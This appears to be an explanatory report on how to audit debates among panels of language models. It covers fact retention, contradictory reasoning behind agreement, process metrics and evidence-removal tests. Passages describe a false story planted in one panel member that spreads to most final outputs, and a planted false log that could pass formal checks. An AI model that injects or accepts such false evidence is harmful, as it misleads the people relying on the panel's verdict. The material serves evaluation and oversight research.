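The rule can't act when a panel is unanimous, and unanimous answers were no safer in these debates. One question set, WinoGrande, asks which of two things a word in a sentence refers to, so one side of every split must be right. The published counts imply that the majority was right on 86% of the split questions and about 84% of the unanimous ones. Of the majority's 51 errors on that set, 30 came from unanimous votes, and a company that checked only split votes would have missed them.

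## Checking the reasons behind an agreement

One of Shu's judges dropped a correct bug finding to join a unanimous vote, and only the transcript shows this. Vote counts show how members changed their votes, but an auditor has to examine their arguments to find out whether they still had their evidence when they agreed and whether their reasons were consistent with each other.

### Following single facts through a discussion

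*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents DELIBTRACE, a method for tracking which facts members keep during a discussion. Its example is a debate about universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The members began with different evidence and with qualifications about how to interpret it. Over the rounds, their claims became more general, they dropped the concrete evidence and the qualifications, and they ended with a shared but biased conclusion.

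DELIBTRACE begins with a background text, such as a news article, and a yes-or-no question about it. GPT-5 prepares the facts in three steps:

1. It splits the text into short statements that make sense on their own and that a reader can verify.
2. It merges overlapping statements and removes marginal ones, leaving at most 15.
3. It marks a statement as critical if it could influence the answer.

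For the payment app, "Nobody can reverse the database change" would be critical, and "The release notes are four pages long" would not.

GPT-5 then sorts the facts into four overlapping sets, none of which contains all the facts. Each member receives one set and an assigned answer, and writes an opening message that mentions every fact in its set. For three rounds, the members read one another's messages and update their views. After each round, GPT-5 lists the original facts that each message expresses. A fact that a message only partly supports counts as missing.

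The retention score divides the number of facts that two sets share by the number that appear in either:

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

For the whole panel, X contains all the facts the members received, and Y contains those that still appear in at least one message. For a single member, X contains the facts it received, and Y contains those in its latest message.

Wan and colleagues tested panels of copies of one model on 1,044 news stories and 710 personal dilemmas from Reddit. The table shows the percentage of critical facts that remained somewhere in the panel when every member read every other member's messages.

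| | Opening messages | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, dilemmas | 100 | 79.0 | 60.1 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4.1, news | 100 | 65.9 | 43.5 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3, dilemmas | 100 | 92.9 | 84.7 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3, news | 99.9 | 84.9 | 72.7 | 64.8 |
| Qwen 3.5, dilemmas | 100 | 95.2 | 85.2 | 78.3 |
| Qwen 3.5, news | 99.8 | 92.4 | 80.0 | 71.5 |

As a control, copies of GPT-4.1 revised their messages alone. They lost 19.2% of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with 67.8% in the discussions. Most of the loss therefore depended on the exchange, though lack of space may explain part of it. The prompt asked for one paragraph per round. A member revising alone had to fit about five facts into it, while a member in a discussion also had to respond to everyone else. GPT-4.1, which lost the most facts, also wrote the shortest descriptions of 100 other news articles, averaging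 87 words compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini. Wan and colleagues didn't test whether longer messages would preserve more facts.

### Six facts about a passport

One of the Reddit dilemmas shows how the tracing works. The poster had booked a trip abroad with her boyfriend, at about $1,000 each. His passport had expired in May 2018, and she had reminded him and argued with him about it several times. She now planned to say nothing more and to travel alone if he didn't renew it in time. The panel had to decide whether she was wrong.

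One copy of GPT-4.1 began with six facts and the assigned answer that she was wrong. By the third round, its message included two of those facts and one it hadn't started with, and no longer mentioned the passport or the couple's argument. The starting and third-round sets share two facts and contain seven different facts in total, so its score is 2/7, or 28.6%. Across the panel, 40% of the facts remained.

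The score for single members is flawed because it falls when a member learns from others. If this member had kept all six facts and added four from its peers, it would have scored 6/10, or 60%. The panel's score avoids this problem because the panel as a whole starts with every fact.

Wan and colleagues classify this member as having reversed its position, probably because others persuaded it after it had lost the facts. However, its last message concludes that the author's choice "isn't wrong" but that one final warning would be slightly better. The classifier could only answer yes or no, so it labeled a partial shift as a reversal. The member also said it shifted because constant reminders could make the relationship unhealthy. That argument, which needed only a few of the facts, may have persuaded it.

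To measure how much the members disagree, Wan and colleagues calculate the entropy of their answers, where p is the share of members giving each answer:

H = −Σ p × log p

Using natural logarithms, entropy is 0.69 for an even split, 0.56 for a split of three to one, and 0 for unanimity. It fell steadily over the rounds, but the initial disagreement was performative because the prompts had assigned the answers. Later prompts allowed members to change them, so some of the drop may only reflect members leaving positions they wouldn't have taken unprompted.

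### Did the missing facts matter?

A summary can omit many facts and still be fair. Wan and colleagues therefore asked GPT-5 whether the facts the panel retained would seriously mislead a reader about the original story. The answer was yes for 31.0% of the dilemmas after one round and 64.5% after three. For the news stories, the figure rose from 33.9% to 58.4%. GPT-5 had also extracted the facts, marked the critical ones and traced them, so if it misread a story, the error could affect every step.

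A further test used dilemmas on which almost everyone agreed and which a single model judged correctly after reading the full story. The panels reached the wrong verdict in 19.2% of these cases. Wan and colleagues attribute these errors to lost facts, but no panel member had the full story, and the prompts had assigned some members the wrong answer. A vote on the opening messages would show how many of these panels were already wrong before the discussion.

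Telling members to be stubborn kept them from agreeing but barely changed how many facts they retained, so lasting disagreement doesn't show that a panel still has its evidence. Mixing models seemed to help more. A panel of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 59.8% of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with 35.7% for a panel of three GPT versions. But panels that used only one of GPT-4.1, Gemini or Qwen averaged 56%, so most of the advantage may come from including models that drop fewer facts.

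Wan and colleagues also gave one panel member a false story based on the news article. The false story appeared in 58.9% of the final outputs, although GPT-4.1 recognized every such story as false when it had the full article. These panels kept 19.3% of the critical facts. Wan and colleagues compare this with 46.5% without the false story, but that figure matches their result for the dilemmas. News panels without a false story kept 32.2%, so the false story probably reduced retention by about half as much as they report.

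Three people checked parts of the method. When they chose which of two facts was critical, they matched GPT-5 in 76.7% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They matched it more often when identifying the facts in a message (90.0%) and the message's position (98.0%). An auditor can therefore trust the tracing more than the judgment of which facts are critical.

### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

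Even when a panel loses no facts, its members can agree for reasons that contradict one another. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of three members who recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One explains that the drug stimulates β1 receptors, another that it blocks M2 receptors, and the third that it inhibits the enzyme acetylcholinesterase. The recommendation is right, but only the M2 explanation is correct. A drug that inhibited the enzyme would tend to slow the heart further.

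Wang and Yang's method, CARA, compares the reasoning of members who gave the majority answer. It splits each response into steps and compares every step with every step in another member's response. If a language model trained to detect contradictions finds one between two steps, the pair scores −1. Otherwise, a second model scores the pair by how similar the steps are in meaning. Each step keeps its highest score, and CARA averages these scores in both directions.

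CARA can miss a contradiction because it keeps only the best match for each step. Suppose one member writes, "Atropine blocks M2 receptors," and another writes, "Atropine stimulates β1 receptors. Atropine is the first choice here." Comparing the first member's step with the second member's first sentence gives −1, but comparing it with the next sentence might give 0.6, and CARA keeps the 0.6. Under the formula as printed, a step counts toward the contradiction rate only if it contradicts every step in the other response.

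Wang and Yang tested panels of three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B on two sets of about 500 medical questions. They compared ordinary debate with a structured version, in which members had to support each claim with a named medical fact. In the debate round, members also had to agree with, disagree with or extend a specific claim by a peer.

| | Contradictory steps, before and after | Similarity, before and after |
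|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate, MedQA | 10.4%, 3.5% | 0.801, 0.787 |
| Ordinary debate, MedThink-Bench | 14.4%, 5.4% | 0.801, 0.769 |
| Structured debate, MedQA | 11.7%, 9.8% | 0.835, 0.912 |
| Structured debate, MedThink-Bench | 13.7%, 12.7% | 0.836, 0.914 |

Ordinary debate reduced contradictions but also made the reasoning less similar, a combination that Wang and Yang call the consistency illusion. The evidence for it is mixed, because about 15% of the questions had no majority after ordinary debate and so were not scored. When Wang and Yang counted all of these as fully contradictory, the contradiction rate on MedQA rose to 18.2%, above the 10.8% for a panel that never debated. Contradictions may therefore have seemed to fall only because difficult questions were left out.

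They also gave the missing questions a low score for overall alignment and found that debate still scored below the independent panel. This doesn't test the claim, because assuming low scores can only make debate look worse. Among the questions with scores, debate's disadvantage could have been due to chance on MedQA but was clearer on MedThink-Bench. Lower similarity can also be harmless, since members who answer different objections will write about different things.

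The structured debate's higher similarity has the opposite problem, because members who use the same format and restate one another's claims will sound more alike. CARA can't distinguish shared understanding from imitation, so a member that copied a peer's whole explanation would get an almost perfect score.

Three people rated the alignment of 50 pairs of responses. Their ratings agreed closely with one another but correlated only weakly with CARA's combined score (0.26). A correlation that strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Wang and Yang point out that both responses in every pair gave the same answer and that the pairs scored within a narrow range, which makes a strong correlation harder to find.

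### A warning or independent support?

A separate study with the same main title, *The Consistency Illusion*, examines content moderation. It compares models' reasoning and their yes-or-no decisions, and sorts each case into one of four states:

| | Same decision | Different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar reasoning | Convergent agreement | Convergent disagreement |
| Different reasoning | Divergent agreement | Divergent disagreement |

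Of 600 items, 118 (about 20%) showed divergent agreement. These cases differed from those with real disagreement by 0.80 standard deviations. That is a large average difference, but the groups would still overlap considerably. If both had bell curves with the same spread, a random case from the higher group would score higher than one from the lower group about 71% of the time. Sorting cases into the four states identified highly contested ones better than measuring differences in reasoning alone.

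An agreement can be stronger when panel members reach it for different reasons. Suppose a release is equally likely to be sound or bad, and two members find unrelated faults, each of which triples the odds that it is bad. Together, the faults raise those odds to nine to one, or 90%. If both members report the same fault from the same document, the odds are only three to one, or 75%. A decision with two separate grounds also holds if one of them turns out to be wrong.

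Different reasons for the same decision are a warning if they can't all be true. One member might say, "Hold, because nobody can reverse the database change," and another, "Hold, because reversing it would delete tonight's payments." The second reason assumes a reversal is possible. At least one member is mistaken, and engineers who follow the wrong explanation may fix the wrong problem.

In content moderation, the reasons may also reflect different readings of a rule. One model leaves a post up because it is satire, and another because its threat is too vague to break the rule. They agree about this post but would probably disagree about a serious threat with the same wording. According to the moderation study, such differences may reflect real uncertainty about values, so a designer shouldn't treat them all as errors to remove.

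An auditor should check whether the panelists' reasons can all be true and whether each would justify the decision by itself. The auditor can't determine either from a low similarity score between the reasons. High similarity between reasons from copies of one model isn't independent support, because the copies share their training.

### Scoring how members move

Pitre and colleagues, whose study appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, score the path to an agreement. In each round, every member takes a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and a language model grades its reasoning from 0 to 1. They calculate four measures of the process:

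- Engagement is the average size of members' changes of position, with each change multiplied by the grade for its reasoning.
- Responsiveness is how often members move closer to the others' previous average position, again weighted by the grades.
- Influence asymmetry measures dominance. A member gains influence whenever another member moves toward its previous position.
- Balance is high when positions converge gradually, and low when they converge in one jump or repeatedly move together and apart.

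If p is the list of members' shares of the total influence, H(p) its entropy and A the number of members, then

asymmetry = 1 − H(p) / log A

A score of 0 means equal influence, and 1 means that one member has all of it. For balance, let C_total be the total fall in the spread of positions, C_max the largest fall in one round, V the number of reversals and T the number of rounds. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

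balance = (1 − C_max / C_total) × (1 − V / (T − 2))

Suppose three members are deciding whether to release the app tonight, with positions of 2, 2 and −2. If the dissenter gives in and moves to 2, the other two share the influence equally, and asymmetry is 0.37. If the dissenter's warning about the database persuades both of the others to move to −2, asymmetry is 1, the worst possible score. Balance is 0 in both cases because the panel converged in one round. A panel whose members never move gets a perfect balance score of 1 because of the tiny constant.

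Pitre and colleagues designed these measures for members who represent different groups and should have equal influence, such as the parties to a city planning dispute. They acknowledge that unequal influence can be desirable when one member knows the answer, and the release decision is closer to that case. Responsiveness can reward conformity, because a member that follows the majority moves toward the group. Only the grade for its reasoning can then lower its score, so a plausible excuse for conforming may earn full credit. Members may also move toward the group when they reconsider alone, and these measures don't subtract that movement.

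To test the measures, Pitre and colleagues prompted members to misbehave. Each measure fell most when members violated the property it was meant to detect. Engagement dropped by 81% when members refused to change position, and balance dropped by 76% when they converged too early. Responsiveness fell by only 31% when members agreed without evidence.

They also asked people to choose the better deliberation in each of 60 pairs of debates on city planning and 60 pairs on politics. The four measures together matched the majority's choice in 70% to 75% of cases, while whether the panel reached consensus matched it in 51% to 57%. But the annotators had instructions to consider engagement, responsiveness, fair influence and coherence, so their choices show that the measures capture roughly what people mean by those words, not that such debates produce better decisions.

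A test with 100 MMLU-Pro questions addresses that point more directly. The average of the four measures correlated with correctness at 0.52 to 0.57. When the first majority was wrong, panels with high scores reached the right answer in 74% of cases, compared with 40% for panels with low scores. Part of this difference comes from the scoring itself, because engagement counts changed answers and a wrong majority can't recover without them. Accuracy also leveled off or fell at the highest scores for several measures, so a company shouldn't simply maximize them.

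### Conditions and tests in TRACE

Chang and Chang give four conditions for an informative exchange: separate contexts, a critic judged by the faults it finds, different starting assumptions, and an outside standard. These concern how a panel is set up, so a company can partly check them from the prompts and the choice of models. Chang and Chang judge that debate among copies of one model meets the first condition, partly meets the second and fails the other two, while formal debates like those of Irving and colleagues meet all four. Chang and Chang argue that these differences explain why debate helps in some studies and disappoints in others. But they rated the methods after the results were known, and the methods differ in many other ways. An experiment that added one condition at a time would test the explanation better.

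They also define six metrics for judging whether to trust a convergence, but they report no results and explicitly don't claim that the metrics correlate with truth. The table lists these six, starting with the reruns, along with the measures from the other studies.

| Measure | What it needs | What can fool it | Check against people or right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts retained | Source text and transcript | Repeating facts without using them | People checked the tracing; effect on decisions not isolated |
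| Entropy of answers | Positions in each round | Assigned positions | People checked the position labels |
| CARA | Transcripts from members who agree | Copying or a shared format | Weak match with ratings of 50 pairs |
| Divergent agreement | Written reasoning and decisions | Reasons that differ but are compatible | Compared with simpler ways to flag contested cases |
| Engagement and responsiveness | Positions and graded reasoning | Conformity with a plausible excuse | Human preferences and right answers |
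| Asymmetry and balance | Positions and graded reasoning | A lone member who is right, or a panel that never moves | Human preferences and right answers |
| Reruns with different roles, order or random seeds | Repeated debates | A bias that appears in every run | Only proposed |
| Movement that coincides with new evidence | Probabilities and a dated evidence record | Copying in a turn when evidence arrives | Only proposed |
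| Removal of evidence | Repeated verdicts | Evidence that duplicates other evidence | Only proposed |
| Disagreement that widens, then narrows as evidence arrives | Each member's probabilities in every turn | Opposition written into the prompts | Only proposed |
| Effective panel size | Questions with known answers | Test questions unlike the real decisions | Kohli used the same formula with reference answers |
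| Verdict of an outside judge | The evidence record and a judge who didn't take part | Blind spots that the judge shares | Only proposed |

The rerun test could have exposed the advantage of the expert who always spoke first in Ricaud and Galushko's constitutional debates. Wan and colleagues' results show a weakness in the test with an outside judge. If the panel has lost a critical fact, the record may not contain it, and the judge may repeat the panel's mistake. Giving the judge the original documents as well would reduce this risk.

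### Taking the evidence away

The most direct way to check whether evidence produced a verdict is to remove the evidence and judge again. According to Chang and Chang, the verdict should change when decisive evidence is removed, but not when a turn containing only rhetoric is deleted or reworded. Qian used neutral filler, and Batra and colleagues used shortened messages, to test a similar idea on individual panel members, whereas this test applies it to the panel's decision.

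For the payment app, the company can compare the panel's votes with and without the log of the reversed database change, as it did with its critic's objections. If the approval rate stays the same, the log made no visible difference, even if the members often cited it.

The company has to remove the log before the debate begins. If it deletes the log only from the final record, the adjudicator can still read a member's remark that the engineers reversed the change in four minutes. Judging the same transcript again would also test only the adjudicator, because the members have already finished arguing.

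The test can also mislead when a decision has more than one good reason. Suppose the company finds two faults, an irreversible database change and a lack of engineers on duty tonight, and the panel votes as follows:

| Faults described in the documents | Share of runs that end in "hold" |
|---|---|
| Both | 95% |
| Only the database change | 93% |
| Only the lack of engineers | 90% |
| Neither | 15% |

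Removing either fault alone changes almost nothing, which could make it look as if the verdict didn't depend on the evidence. Removing both shows that the panel relied on them. An agreement supported by independent reasons is therefore especially likely to fail a test that removes one item at a time. The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of items. Five documents have 32 combinations, which would take 640 debates at 20 runs each, so the company would have to concentrate on the few items that members cite most.

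A panel can pass this test and still be wrong. If someone plants a false log and the panel approves the release because of it, the verdict depends on evidence, as the test requires. Chang and Chang acknowledge that a record can satisfy every formal check and still contain invented evidence. To catch the false log for the payment app, an engineer would have to compare it with the database.
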